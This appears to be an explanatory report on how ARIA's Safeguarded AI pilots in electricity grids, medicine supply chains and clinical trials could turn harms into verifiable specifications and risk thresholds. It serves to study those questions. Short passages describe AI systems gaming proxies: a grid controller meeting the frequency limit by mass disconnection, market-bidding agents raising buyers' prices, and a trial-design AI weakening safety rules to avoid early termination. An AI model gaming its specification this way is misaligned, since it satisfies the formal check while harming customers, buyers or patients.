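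The veto depends on the list of options, which gives power to whoever writes the list. If the network company adds $10^{-2}$, which nobody accepts, the 30 prefer only half the list to $10^{-3}$. The right-hand side becomes 0.5, so they lose their veto over $10^{-3}$. The third principle repairs this case. Dong and colleagues apply a final filter that compares options in pairs and ignores how a voter ranks two options she accepts. The 70 accept both $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, so the preference of the other 30 decides between them, and only $10^{-4}$ remains. In this example, the full method picks the strictest threshold the majority can accept.

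They tested their rules on five datasets. One contains 319 cases in which people judged AI answers to ethical questions, and another has 60 cases built from a survey on who should receive donated kidneys. In 50 of the 319 cases and 37 of the 60, majority voting approved at least one option that a proportional minority veto would have excluded. But in every kidney case, the veto alone allowed an option that fewer than half the voters accepted. The approval-weighted version avoided both failures.

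None of this data comes from an ARIA pilot or concerns a tolerated probability of harm, and grid operators appear only as an opening example. The theory also assumes that voters answer truthfully, an assumption that failed for both kinds of mean. Dong and colleagues leave the required level of support to each application, suggesting that 90% might suit some and 40% others, so someone has to choose that level before the voters can settle another number.

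### Endorsement on reflection

In her 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that if the sociotechnical area succeeds, specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". A poll alone would not meet this standard, because people's first answers about small probabilities may be confused. A resident might accept a daily blackout risk of one in 10,000 but reject the equivalent annual risk of 3.6%. Someone who has thought about it should answer both questions consistently, and a deliberative panel could at least test for that.

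But consistency doesn't determine the number. Two panels could hear the same evidence, arrive at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, and both claim to have reflected. Ammann doesn't say whether a factor of ten counts as "close", and in most of the examples above it would decide whether a controller passes. An organiser could repeat the exercise with several panels and publish the spread of their answers. A narrow spread would be some evidence that the standard has a definite answer, while a wide one would mean that the result depends as much on the choice of panel as on the reflection.

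The word "would" is also a difficulty because it allows a specification to meet the standard without anyone having asked the public. A company could argue that customers would accept $10^{-4}$ if they understood the savings, and the patients could answer that customers would reject it if they had spent a night with a failing ventilator. Both claims are hard to refute without an actual deliberation. Dong and colleagues' requirement is easier to check. Whenever society refuses an option, it must be possible to identify the voters or the better option responsible. However, this requirement concerns what people reported, which may not be what they would think after reflection.

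The report also has to define who counts as "affected publics". Bachmann and colleagues include everyone a system affects, and would first ask them whether to use AI for the task at all. A panel that meets only to choose a threshold can't decide against using AI. In practice, Bachmann and colleagues expect civil society groups or regulators to represent many people, which makes participation easier but means the threshold also depends on the representatives' judgement.

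A proof that a system meets a risk threshold cannot make up for a lack of consent to that threshold, and the proof's precision may make the lack of consent harder to notice. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, without a risk tolerance that society accepts, AI developers can use the vocabulary of safety engineering for speculative or unverifiable thresholds. A certificate for a threshold of $10^{-4}$ avoids part of this criticism because anyone with access can check the proof, but the patients could still fairly ask who agreed to that number.

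### No documented threshold in the pilots

There is no record of a pilot using a risk threshold set through deliberation. ARIA's theses, calls and programme pages don't mention one, and neither does the Warwick team's paper on consent or the AI & Democracy Foundation's website.

The timetable made such a threshold unlikely. ARIA closed its applications call on 2 October 2024, 13 days before it opened the sociotechnical one. It planned to choose the sociotechnical teams in February 2025 and sign contracts within eight weeks, so an 18-month project would end around autumn 2026, after the pilots were due to finish in March. Dong and colleagues published their method in September 2026, too late for a pilot to use it.

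ARIA didn't require the two groups to work together either. In the call, it said that sociotechnical teams "may" collaborate with others, such as the teams building interfaces and the machine-learning organisation. It measured success by whether a project could shape the design and use of AI systems, through outputs such as theories, algorithms or philosophical insights, so a team could succeed without producing a threshold. The pilot teams, whose drafting ARIA had left to product developers and end users, therefore had to take their limits from existing regulations and operating standards or use their own judgement.

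## 2025 to 2026: electricity grids

ARIA funded two electricity pilots. SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford, coordinates small devices in homes, and SAINTES, at the University of Exeter, is about decision support for energy systems. These teams had more existing limits to draw on than any other pilot team, because British regulations and operating standards already set how far a grid's frequency and voltage may deviate.

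While the pilots were running, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gave two examples of safety requirements for a grid: never letting the voltage drop below some level, and always keeping some number of minutes of backup power. It did not specify the level or the number of minutes. Both requirements are proxies for harm, since neither mentions customers.

### SAGEflex and a thousand simulated homes

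Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid over the next decade. By shifting their consumption slightly, these devices could offer as much flexibility as several large power stations, but instructing each one from a control room would take too much computation and communication. SAGEflex instead uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device has its own AI agent and the agents learn in simulation to act well together. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, system operators have not adopted the technique because it lacks safety guarantees.

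*ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page of PSAL Oxford, the research group that leads the pilot, lists three aims: a curriculum of test problems, a software platform for training and benchmarking agents, and an extension of that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. The page also lists two papers from 2026, one about homes and one about AI data centres that cut their power use within seconds when the grid's frequency falls.

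*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) simulates 1,000 homes on a standard test network. Each home has one device, which is a battery in 334 homes, a heat pump in 333 and a small generator in 333. There are no electric cars. Each device is controlled by its own agent, a very small neural network. Every 15 minutes, the agent takes eight numbers as input, including the electricity price, the outdoor temperature, the state of its device and the voltage at its home, and sets how much power the device should take or supply. The agents never communicate with each other.

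Voltage is the constraint that links the homes. It should stay within 5% of its nominal value, or between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. The devices also have their own limits. A battery must end the day with enough charge for the next day, a heated home must stay within a comfort band, and a generator can change its output only at a limited rate. Zhou and colleagues leave out limits on the current in each line, on the grounds that voltage is usually the tighter constraint on real distribution networks.

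During training, the agents may break these limits but pay a penalty for it:

$$\text{loss}=\text{cost}+\sum_r\lambda_r V_r,\qquad \lambda_r\leftarrow\max(0,\;\lambda_r+\alpha V_r).$$

$V_r$ measures how badly the agents break constraint $r$, $\lambda_r$ is the penalty weight for breaking it, and $\alpha$ sets how fast that weight increases. The weight rises from one round of training to the next as long as the agents keep breaking the constraint. A model of the network's physics calculates how each home's power affects the voltage, so the training can correct the homes responsible. This method reduces violations but does not guarantee that they reach zero.

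The table shows the highest voltages on one test day. A phase is one of the three circuits that share a distribution line, and each home connects to one of them.

| Phase | Without the voltage penalty | With the voltage penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0810 | 1.0581 |
| Second | 1.0489 | 1.0550 |
| Third | 1.0862 | 1.0595 |

The largest violation fell from 0.0362 to 0.0095 per unit, and the day's total cost rose by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. But the second phase, which had been within the 1.05 limit, exceeded it. The penalty does little to discourage this, because it measures only the worst point on the network at each moment. Other homes can go out of range without increasing the penalty, as long as another home is further out.

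Zhou and colleagues then ran the agents on 31 consecutive days of new data. The homes cost about 12% less to run than under a naive baseline in which batteries stay idle, heat pumps hold a constant temperature and generators run at full power. This baseline is another version of "doing nothing", and a poor one for measuring harm, because generators at full power can raise the voltage by themselves.

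The paper gives no tolerated probability of a violation and no certificate, and tests could hardly replace them. If a controller ran for 31 independent days without a violation, that would show with 95% confidence only that the daily probability of one was below about 9%. Showing by tests alone that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such days, or 82 years.

### SAINTES and a related benchmark

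Much less has been published about SAINTES, and apparently nothing that states its constraints, its method of guarantee or any result. The closest published work is a benchmark for AI controllers, and two of its authors have links to the pilot. They and their co-authors credit a Singapore university and a British research council for funding, not ARIA, so the benchmark can't count as a result of SAINTES, though it does show how researchers in this field write down constraints.

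*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets five tasks, from bidding in an electricity market to running a data centre's own power supply. In each task the controller earns a reward, and the software separately records "safety costs" such as overloaded lines. In one task, a transmission operator decides which of 54 generators to run over 24 hours, using British demand data. A controller optimised only for cost spent £1.58 million a day, with overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations and reserve shortfalls in 7%. With a penalty on each type of violation, similar to the one in GradMAP, the daily cost rose to £3.50 million, the reserve shortfalls disappeared and the overload rate fell to 6%.

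That is still 600 times Dalrymple's example threshold of one in 10,000, and the overload rate rose under conditions that the controller had not trained on. It reached 16% when Pan and colleagues cut the lines' ratings to 85%, and 9% when they raised demand by 15%. They warn that good scores on the benchmark don't guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

### The limits British grids already work to

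Britain's grid runs at 50 Hz, a frequency that reflects the speed at which its large generators turn together. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, so the frequency shows from second to second whether the two are in balance. The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 set limits for frequency and voltage. Network companies also give each line a thermal rating, because an overheated line sags and may fail. The government's 2013 reliability standard concerns whether the country has enough generating capacity.

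| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Voltage in homes | 10% above to 6% below 230 volts |
| Voltage on lines from 1,000 to 132,000 volts | within 6% of nominal |
| Current in a line | its thermal rating, which changes with the season |
| Reliability standard | shortfalls expected in at most 3 hours a year |

Whether a controller passes depends on which voltage band is applied. On GradMAP's test day, the highest voltage was 1.0862 per unit without the penalty and 1.0595 with it. Both exceed the 5% band that Zhou and colleagues chose. The British rule allows 6% at the test network's voltage, so the controller with the penalty would just pass and the other would fail. Both would pass under the rule for household supplies.

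Only the reliability standard takes account of what an interruption costs customers. The government divided the yearly cost of keeping an extra megawatt of capacity, about £47,000, by the value that customers put on a megawatt-hour they don't receive, about £17,000:

$$\frac{47{,}000}{17{,}000}\approx 2.8\ \text{hours a year}.$$

Another power station is worth its cost once shortfalls average more than roughly three hours a year. Because the standard is an average, a country that was short for 30 hours once in ten years would meet it, just like one that was short for three hours every year. A shortfall in this sense doesn't necessarily mean a blackout, because the operator can first take emergency measures, such as asking power stations for their maximum output.

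The frequency and voltage limits have no probability attached. To make either into a harm specification, someone has to add one.

### A frequency limit as a harm specification

Frequency is the easiest variable to start with, because a single value applies to nearly the whole country. A specification meant to stay close to actual harm would set the lower edge of the band at 48.8 Hz, where relays at substations automatically disconnect a first block of customers to save the rest of the system. The legal limit is higher, at 49.5 Hz, but a short dip below it harms few people.

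For the period, take one day, because Dalrymple's guarantees cover a limited time before the operator has to verify the system again.

The uncertain conditions are harder to choose, because the list has to include failures that cause each other. After a sudden loss of supply $\Delta P$, the frequency begins to change at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E},$$

where $f_0$ is 50 Hz and $E$ is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If $E$ is 200 gigawatt-seconds, a loss of 1.1 gigawatts makes the frequency fall by about 0.14 Hz a second. In 2019 many small generators still had relays that switched them off when the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz a second, because such a change can mean that a generator has become cut off from the main grid. The first loss could therefore cause a second. A world model that contained only large power stations would miss this, and if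 nobody has a full record of the relays' settings, the proof should cover every plausible combination of them.

For the threshold, Dalrymple mentions that nuclear safety standards often require the chance of dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 a year. That is about $2.7\times10^{-7}$ a day.

The baseline here is today's operators, since an idle control room would excuse nearly anything the AI did. Let $f_{\text{AI}}$ be the frequency with the AI in control and $f_{\text{op}}$ the frequency with the operators in control under the same conditions. With $K$ again standing for the combinations of unknowns that have no probabilities, the specification is

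$$\max_{k\in K}P\Big(\min_t f_{\text{AI}}(t)\le 48.8\;\wedge\;\min_t f_{\text{op}}(t)>48.8\;\Big|\;k\Big)<2.7\times10^{-7},$$

where $t$ runs over one day. Neither pilot has published a specification like this one.

The comparison with the operators makes a large difference. British relays disconnected customers in this way in May 2008 and August 2019, about once a decade. A limit of one in 10,000 a year without that comparison would be about a thousand times stricter than that record, and the grid as people run it now would not meet it.

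### The outage of 9 August 2019

The energy regulator Ofgem and the system operator, then part of National Grid, both published reports on the second of these events. At 4.52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are routine, and the line was soon back in service. But the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas-fired power station lost output at almost the same time, and many small generators switched themselves off.

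The operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of backup, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected, but the losses grew to nearly 1,900 megawatts. The frequency fell to 49.1 Hz and had started to recover when Little Barford lost more output. The frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, and the relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers.

The frequency returned to normal in about five minutes, and the network companies reconnected everyone within about 45 minutes. Rail passengers were stuck for much longer, although the overhead lines supplying the trains stayed live. On one family of Siemens trains serving London, the on-board electronics shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart some of these trains, but about 30 had to wait for a technician and blocked the track for other trains.

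A test for 48.8 Hz correctly marks the day as a failure. But if the frequency had stopped falling at 48.9 Hz, the test would have recorded a success and no home would have lost power, yet the same trains would have stopped. An author could raise the threshold to 49 Hz, but only after learning about the trains, and the new figure would serve no purpose once the manufacturer changed the trains' software. The proxy can also miss a harm entirely. When a digger cuts a cable, a street loses power while the frequency stays at 50 Hz.

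An AI that optimises against this specification could exploit the difference by disconnecting two million homes at once whenever the frequency fell towards 49 Hz. This would keep the frequency above 48.8 Hz and satisfy the formula. To prevent this, the specification needs a second limit, on the number of customers who lose supply.

### Customers behind the limits

Even a limit on that number would treat all customers alike. The relays switch off whole areas, and the network companies decide in advance which substations to disconnect first. In 2019 the relays cut off Newcastle Airport along with the surrounding homes. The effect on frequency depends on how many megawatts the relays remove, so cutting off a district with a clinic has the same effect as cutting off a district of empty offices that uses the same amount of power.

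The companies know about some of the people most at risk through their Priority Services Register, which lists customers who may need help in a power cut, including those who depend on medical equipment. Registered customers get warnings and support, but they can still be disconnected because a relay at a substation can't exclude individual houses. If a patient's ventilator has a 30-minute battery, a 20-minute outage may do no harm, but a 45-minute one may be fatal. Ofgem's interruption statistics cover cuts of at least three minutes and record how many customers lost power and for how long, but not what happened to them. Dalrymple reports that at least eight people died in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which a frequency record would not show.

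Customers can also lose supply in one of the PowerZooJax tasks, where a controller may reduce or postpone the demand of six large loads. The controller is rewarded for lowering energy losses in the network, and the only safety cost is for voltage outside the limits. As Pan and colleagues describe the task, neither measure gets worse when a customer goes without electricity.

Heating is a similar problem for SAGEflex, because the flexibility that it wants comes partly from heat pumps. Zhou and colleagues use a simple thermal model of a home. With the heat pump off and the air outside at a steady $\vartheta_{\text{out}}$, the indoor temperature after $t$ hours is

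$$\vartheta(t)=\vartheta_{\text{out}}+\big(\vartheta(0)-\vartheta_{\text{out}}\big)e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is larger for a better-insulated home. Suppose it is freezing outside and two homes start at 20°C. After two hours without heating, a home with a $\tau$ of 20 hours is at about 18°C, while one with a $\tau$ of eight hours is below 16°C. The same instruction is harmless in the first home and could make an elderly person ill in the second.

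GradMAP gives each home a comfort band and penalises agents for commands that would take the temperature outside it. But the simulation also assumes that a thermostat always stops the temperature at the edge of the band. If "harmed" meant "the room is below the comfort band", the predicate would therefore be false in every trajectory, even when the heat pump was too weak for the weather. The band is also centred on the household's own setting, so a family that keeps the thermostat at 15°C to save money would count as comfortable.

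High electricity prices can harm people even when no physical limit is breached. In PowerZooJax's market task, five generating companies use AI to bid, and the safety cost counts only overloaded lines. If all five bid at their true costs, they make £6,900 a day. The AI bidders learned to make £395,000 a day, more than 50 times as much, and electricity buyers pay the difference. A harm specification that contained only the safety cost would not count this as harm.

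Caution also costs money. Dalrymple puts Britain's spending on balancing the grid at more than £3 billion a year and argues that operators keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready because they can't tell how close they are to a blackout. A controller that could safely run with less reserve would lower bills and let some households afford more heating, but the harm formula doesn't count these benefits.

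### The case for proxies

Engineers still have good reasons to control the grid by frequency, voltage and temperature. Instruments measure these quantities continuously, so a controller can react within seconds, whereas evidence of an injury may take weeks to arrive. A proof about these quantities needs only the physics of the network, but one about ventilator patients would also need personal details that many patients would rather not give a network company.

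The limits are also already agreed and enforceable. After the 2019 outage, the companies responsible for Hornsea and Little Barford each paid £4.5 million into a fund run by Ofgem, because their plants had not stayed connected as the rules required. A pilot's own definition of harm would have no regulator to enforce it. And a single limit protects people against many harms, because if the frequency stays above 48.8 Hz, those relays disconnect nobody, whatever each customer needs electricity for.

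How far a proxy is sufficient depends on where the harm occurs. If a "breach" means that the proxy leaves its band, then

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{breach})+P(\text{harm without a breach}).$$

A certificate for the proxy limits only the first term. That term may be most of the risk for a controller that balances the national grid. For one that shifts household heating, the second term could easily be larger, because a home can get cold while voltage and frequency are perfect. The network company can't measure this because it doesn't have the thermostat readings, but the firm that controls the heat pumps does. That firm could count how often rooms fall below 18°C, for example, and a specification could limit that number directly.

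## 2025 to 2026: medicine supply chains and manufacturing

ARIA funded two pilots on making and delivering medicines. The start-up HASH leads SAILS, which covers supply chains. The University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca run the other, on biopharmaceutical manufacturing, which includes growing drugs such as insulin in living cells. As on the grid, existing rules define some of the harms, such as contamination or a vaccine that gets too warm. Shortages can hurt patients just as badly, but it is much less clear what limit a specification should put on them.

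### What HASH's interviewees would not accept

HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) announced the project with researchers from the University of Oxford. The team planned to model how companies introduce new products, design their networks, decide how much spare stock to hold and deal with shipments that get too warm or too cold. HASH then held more than a hundred interviews during 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies, partly to collect safety criteria, according to its *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. HASH does not mention interviewing patients, pharmacists or hospitals. It describes six uses of AI, each with outcomes to avoid.

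| Use of AI | Outcomes to avoid |
|---|---|
| Keeping shipments at the right temperature | delivering a product that has failed or still needs assessment; any action that makes a temperature breach more likely |
| Scaling a recipe up to a factory | unsafe temperature, heating rate, pressure or stirring speed |
| Overseeing suppliers | a quality problem that nobody deals with; a change of supplier that interrupts critical supply |
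| Planning production | breaking limits on staff or equipment; helping one product at the expense of a more important one |
| Planning capacity 5 to 10 years ahead | a significant shortfall in supply |
| Responding to disruption | breaking regulations; disproportionate harm to one region or patient group |

HASH gives none of these a maximum probability. Some also need more work before a proof checker could use them. One example is the ban on any action that makes a temperature breach more likely. If driving a vaccine from cold storage at an airport to a clinic would raise the chance of a breach from 0.1% to 0.2%, the ban, read literally, would keep the vaccine at the airport indefinitely.

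The second requirement in the list for capacity planning is that "significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required", but HASH must have meant the opposite. A verifier would enforce the requirement as written, even though a human reader corrects the mistake without noticing.

### An expired batch as an unreachable state

HASH models these processes with Petri nets, diagrams that date from the 1960s and suit systems in which many things happen at once. A net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as rectangles, with arrows between them. Places hold tokens. In the simplest nets, a transition can fire when every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition's outgoing arrows lead to. The arrangement of tokens at any moment, called the marking, is the state of the system.

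A Petri net of a warehouse could have three places, "waiting", "released" and "destroyed", and one token for each batch of a drug. One transition releases a batch and another destroys it. In a coloured Petri net, each token also carries data, such as an expiry date, and a transition can have a guard, a condition that the data must meet. *SDCPNs: A Common Language for Complex Systems* (2026), a post in the programme notebook hosted by Ink & Switch, gives the example of a shipping transition that accepts only products with more than a year of shelf life left. In the warehouse example, the guard on release requires the batch to be in date, and the transition records the day of release on the token.

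"No expired batch is ever released" then becomes a statement about the markings that the net can reach from its starting marking $M_0$:

$$\forall M\in R(M_0),\;\;\forall x\in M(\text{released}):\quad \text{release date}(x)<\text{expiry date}(x)$$

Here $R(M_0)$ is the set of all markings that some sequence of firings can produce, and $x$ is any token in "released". The statement holds at the start because "released" is empty. Only the release transition adds tokens there, and its guard rejects expired batches, so no firing can make the statement false. The proof covers every possible order of events and needs no probabilities.

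The statement would be false if it were worded "no batch in 'released' is past its expiry date", because a batch can expire after someone has correctly released it. Protecting the patient would require another guard at the point where a pharmacist hands over the drug.

The proof also covers only the transitions that the modeller has drawn. HASH notes that during a disruption companies may rework a product, or ship stock before desk-based quality reviews are finished. If the net includes a second, unguarded route into "released", the proof fails and the team learns about the gap, but if the modeller doesn't know about the route, the proof succeeds and the warehouse can still release an expired batch. This risk is realistic because HASH found that experts keep much of their decision logic in their heads, including when they can bend the rules.

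### Why a shortage needs a probability

The same method doesn't work for "stock never runs out", because with uncertain demand an empty shelf is nearly always reachable. Ink & Switch's example is a company that refills customers' tanks of liquid nitrogen. One tank holds 54 units, and when the level drops to 15 the company orders 12 more. A plain Petri net has no clock, so it allows the customer to draw nitrogen repeatedly and empty the tank before the tanker arrives.

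Reachability can still expose a bad ordering rule. In a variant of the net, the company reorders whenever the customer has used 8 units, without counting nitrogen that boils away. The tank can then empty before the count reaches 8. No order goes out, and nothing else in the net can fire, so the customer's production line never restarts.

The modeller gives each transition a rate to find out how often a tank runs dry. In the next version, one tanker serves two customers. The busier customer's tank loses about 0.96 units an hour, so the 16 units left when it reorders last about 17 hours. If the tanker has just left for the other customer, it may need 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 for the next trip, or 19 in total. These times vary at random in the model, so the model gives a probability of running out.

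The full version, a stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net, also lets a token's data change continuously and at random. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed it at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to study by observation. In a model of a medicine supply chain, a batch can move from van to warehouse in a single step while its heat exposure builds up gradually.

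Such equations are easy to get wrong. In the post's example about stored food, freshness falls at the rate $ke^{-T/20}$, where $T$ is the temperature. The post says that warmth speeds up the loss, but the minus sign means that warmth slows it. Food at 25°C would stay fresh nearly three times as long as food at 5°C, and a controller that turned off the refrigerator could receive a valid certificate. The formula is only an illustration, and an expert would probably catch the error in review, but a proof checker would not detect it.

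### A stock-out bound

Suppose a hospital needs 20 units of a drug a day on average. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, so daily demand $D$ follows a Poisson distribution, and a delivery each night brings the stock back up to $S$ units. The probability of running out, meaning that demand exceeds the stock, is

$$P(D>S)=\sum_{k=S+1}^{\infty}\frac{20^k e^{-20}}{k!}.$$

| Stock each morning | Probability of running out that day |
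|---|---|
| 30 | 0.013 |
| 38 | 0.00011 |
| 39 | 0.000053 |
| 46 | 0.00000019 |

With 30 units, the hospital runs out on about 1.3% of days, or five days a year. It needs 39 units to bring the daily chance of running out below Dalrymple's example threshold of $10^{-4}$. If the threshold applies to a whole year instead, it needs 46.

Nine extra units therefore cut the risk by a factor of about 250, provided that the demand model is right. If a bad winter raises average demand to 25 units a day, a stock of 39 runs out on 0.34% of days, which is 34 times the limit. A team that distrusted its forecasts could require the bound to hold for every average demand between, say, 15 and 30 units a day, and pay for a larger stock. Stranieri, Kouki and colleagues (2025) study a more realistic problem, in which drugs expire and the pattern of demand changes over time, in *Classical and Deep Reinforcement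 Learning Inventory Control Policies for Pharmaceutical Supply Chains*.

As with the grid, almost no failure would count as harm if the baseline were an AI that orders nothing, because the shelf would then be empty within about two days. A sensible baseline would be the orders the hospital's current planner would have placed.

Some cell therapies are made from the patient's own cells, so manufacturers cannot stock spare doses. If one batch in twenty fails in production, one patient in twenty has to wait for another attempt or go without. A harm specification for these therapies would have to limit failed batches and delays.

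### Patients, waste and the hospital next door

A single limit on stock-outs treats paracetamol and insulin alike. If a hospital runs out of one brand of paracetamol, a nurse can usually give another, but a patient without insulin may be in danger within a day or so. The specification therefore needs either a separate threshold for each drug or a predicate for whether a patient went without treatment. A distributor may lack the data to evaluate that predicate.

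HASH includes medical importance and alternative supplies among the data its systems would use, but lists them alongside shipment value, contractual penalties and priority customers, without ranking them. Its rule against moving stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one therefore protects patients only if someone sets the priorities by medical need. Otherwise, a clinic with a weak contract could lose its vaccine to a larger customer and the system would still meet the specification. ARIA's original call had asked for public-health outcomes, rather than profits, to shape these specifications.

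Extra stock also costs money. If the drug keeps for only a day, a hospital that stocks 39 units throws away about 19 a day on average, compared with about 10 when it stocks 30. At an assumed £200 a unit, the difference is roughly £650,000 a year, which the hospital can't spend on other patients. If the drug keeps for two years, the hospital wastes very little and mainly pays for storage. The stock-out bound is the same for both shelf lives. HASH cites an estimate that vaccine waste in the cold chain already costs Europe €4 billion a year.

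The most serious omission may be other hospitals. Suppose two hospitals with the same demand share a daily supply of 60 units, and only the first is in the world model. To meet the limit of $10^{-4}$, the AI gives the first hospital 39 units, which leaves 21 for the second.

| Arrangement | First hospital runs out | Second hospital runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 units each | 1.3% of days | 1.3% of days |
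| 39 and 21 units | 0.005% of days | 36% of days |

The certificate for the first hospital would be correct, but the harm has moved to patients at the second hospital, whom the model leaves out. If the model included both hospitals, the AI could find a better answer, which is to keep all 60 units in one shared store. Total demand would then exceed supply on only about 0.12% of days. That is still over the limit, but far better for the two hospitals' patients taken together.

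HASH's system for responding to disruption should estimate how much protecting one product or market would harm others, so that it doesn't just shift the risk elsewhere in the network. It should also avoid disproportionate harm to particular regions or patient groups. However, a company can apply these checks only to the part of the network that it models. HASH reports that suppliers and other partners may be unable or unwilling to share data, and it suggests starting small, such as with one product or one site. Early systems would therefore cover the least of the network. Even a complete model of one manufacturer's network would leave out a competitor's patients, who may need the same scarce ingredient.

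### Limits that medicine makers already have

For temperature, a specification can start from established ranges. HASH gives 2 to 8°C as an example for refrigerated products and 15 to 20°C for those kept at ambient temperature. When a reading falls outside the range, staff compare how far and how long the product strayed with what it is known to tolerate. The range is conservative, so a company may have to write off an undamaged product. In one respect the range is a better proxy than grid frequency, because someone examines the doubtful cases before a patient gets the drug.

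Sterility comes even closer to a harm specification. For drugs that manufacturers sterilise in the final container, the European Pharmacopoeia, whose standards also apply in Britain, calls for no more than a one-in-a-million chance that a unit still contains a living microbe. Manufacturers calculate this probability from how quickly the process kills microbes, and then monitor the process, because they could not show it by opening and testing units. Dalrymple wanted this kind of bound, derived from a model, for AI.

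HASH's report gives no such ready-made number for shortages. British manufacturers must warn the government when they expect a shortage, but that rule doesn't set a probability that a programmer could put into a formula.

HASH has treated shortages as a matter of both safety and performance. Its report gives "on-time availability of critical medicines" as an example of what a safety specification should contain. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, later worked through the case of a delayed vaccine shipment in a post for the Ink & Switch notebook. In that example, the AI minimises the risk of running out, together with waste, delay and cost, while the safety specification consists of prohibitions, such as never delivering a batch that has failed.

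If a shortage is treated as a cost, the AI may accept one in exchange for a large enough saving elsewhere, and no certificate limits how often that happens. If the specification limits shortages, the AI has to stay within the limit however much it could save by exceeding it, but somebody has to choose the limit. Vilkinsons explains that "never" means "certified up to probability $\varepsilon$", but he doesn't propose a value for $\varepsilon$.

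### Birmingham and AstraZeneca

Very little is public about the manufacturing pilot. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3*, a project record, lists the partners, names ARIA as the funder and dates the project from 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027. There appear to be no published results and no published account of which process the team is modelling, which failures it treats as unacceptable or who supplied the requirements. The end date is well after March 2026, when the pilots were due to finish. ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress, but the university doesn't explain the date.

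Other work suggests what such a pilot might have to specify. The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) describes a "soft sensor", an AI model that forecasts the concentration of penicillin in a simulated industrial fermentation, so that staff need fewer laboratory tests. Its developers concluded that European manufacturing guidelines would require them to document and test it. To turn a limit on the sensor's error into a harm specification, someone would have to trace how an error would affect the finished batch and account for the checks that might catch a bad batch before it left the factory.

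HASH's scheme for scaling up recipes goes a step further by having the AI recommend settings. A safety layer would reject any combination that breaks the limits on heat, pressure or stirring speed, or that the model predicts will break them. These limits protect the equipment, the workers and the product, but not patients who face a shortage when the factory rejects a batch.

### After the pilots

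By the end of its research year, SAILS had produced a library of process models, realistic synthetic data and the six use cases, but had not published a verified controller. Many of the professionals it interviewed did not want full automation soon and preferred to approve or change an AI's decisions before they took effect. HASH therefore proposed a gradual path that begins with joining up company data and ends with automated action. Formal risk tolerances are among the requirements for the last step, so a company could use the earlier stages for years without deciding how many shortages it would accept.

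ARIA cancelled the second phase of funding that might have taken the pilots further, but HASH has stayed in the programme. It now leads TA1.3, which studies how people and AI agents write and audit world models, specifications and certificates together. HASH developed Petrinaut, an open-source editor and simulator for Petri nets, and uses it in its commercial platform. In May 2026 HASH said it was working with companies on applications in chemicals and biopharmaceuticals, and it invited partners from other industries. It has continued its own research on AI-built world models, which the programme has stepped back from.

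## 2025 to 2026: clinical trials

ARIA funded a pilot on clinical trials. The people who run a trial are still trying to find out what the drug does, but statisticians have put numerical limits on some of a trial's harms for decades. One of these limits rests on a proof that requires no model of the patient. The pilot's team has not published a harm specification that uses these limits or any others.

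### The Lindus Health pilot

Lindus Health, a company that runs trials for drug developers, announced the project in April 2025 (Lindus Health, 2025). Its partner is Nobuko Yoshida's research group at Oxford, which also works on the business-process pilot. The AI was to recommend designs, with "verifiable safety guarantees", to researchers planning a trial. A trial's design specifies who may take part, what dose they get, how many participants to include and when the trial should stop early.

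The company said the AI should avoid hallucination, in which an AI presents something false as fact, and biased decision-making. Both need more work before they could serve as harm predicates. A simple program can check whether a study cited to support a dose exists, but not whether it justifies the dose. An AI trained on past trials that left out older patients may recommend leaving them out again. To call that an error, someone must first decide which patients the trial should include.

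Lindus Health promised shorter set-up times, lower costs and greater accuracy. It charges a fixed price for each study, paid at milestones, so it has a financial reason to avoid delays. The company says errors in healthcare can cause deaths, but its head of product, Nijat Hasanli, says the consequences of poor design range from time-consuming operational tasks to failed trials.

Clinical Insider's *Lindus receives UK funding for safe AI trial design optimization project* (2025) reports that in 2023 the company described a machine-learning method that predicts whether a trial will end early by analysing its protocol, the document that sets out the trial's plan. Early termination would be a poor proxy for harm. Some trials stop because they can't recruit enough people, which wastes effort, but others stop because the drug is hurting participants. An AI that chose designs to minimise the predicted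 chance of early termination could do so by recommending weaker safety rules.

There appear to be no published results from the pilot. ARIA let teams keep their specifications within the programme, so an unpublished specification may exist. The closest thing to a later statement is *Agentic AI and the human element*, in which Ece Kalvaci, a Lindus Health engineer who leads work on machine-learning tools for protocol design, argues for guardrails and for human oversight at every critical decision. This is a sensible way to run a trial, but it relies on people's judgement to limit harm rather than on a proven probability.

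### Protocols that a computer can check

Yoshida specialises in protocols in the computer science sense, which are rules for which program may send which message to which other program, and in what order. Researchers can write these rules as "session types", and a checker then rejects any program that would break them. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) deals with protocols that involve several parties and chance. ARIA also funded Yoshida's separate theory project on probabilistic protocols and listed it as closed by August 2026.

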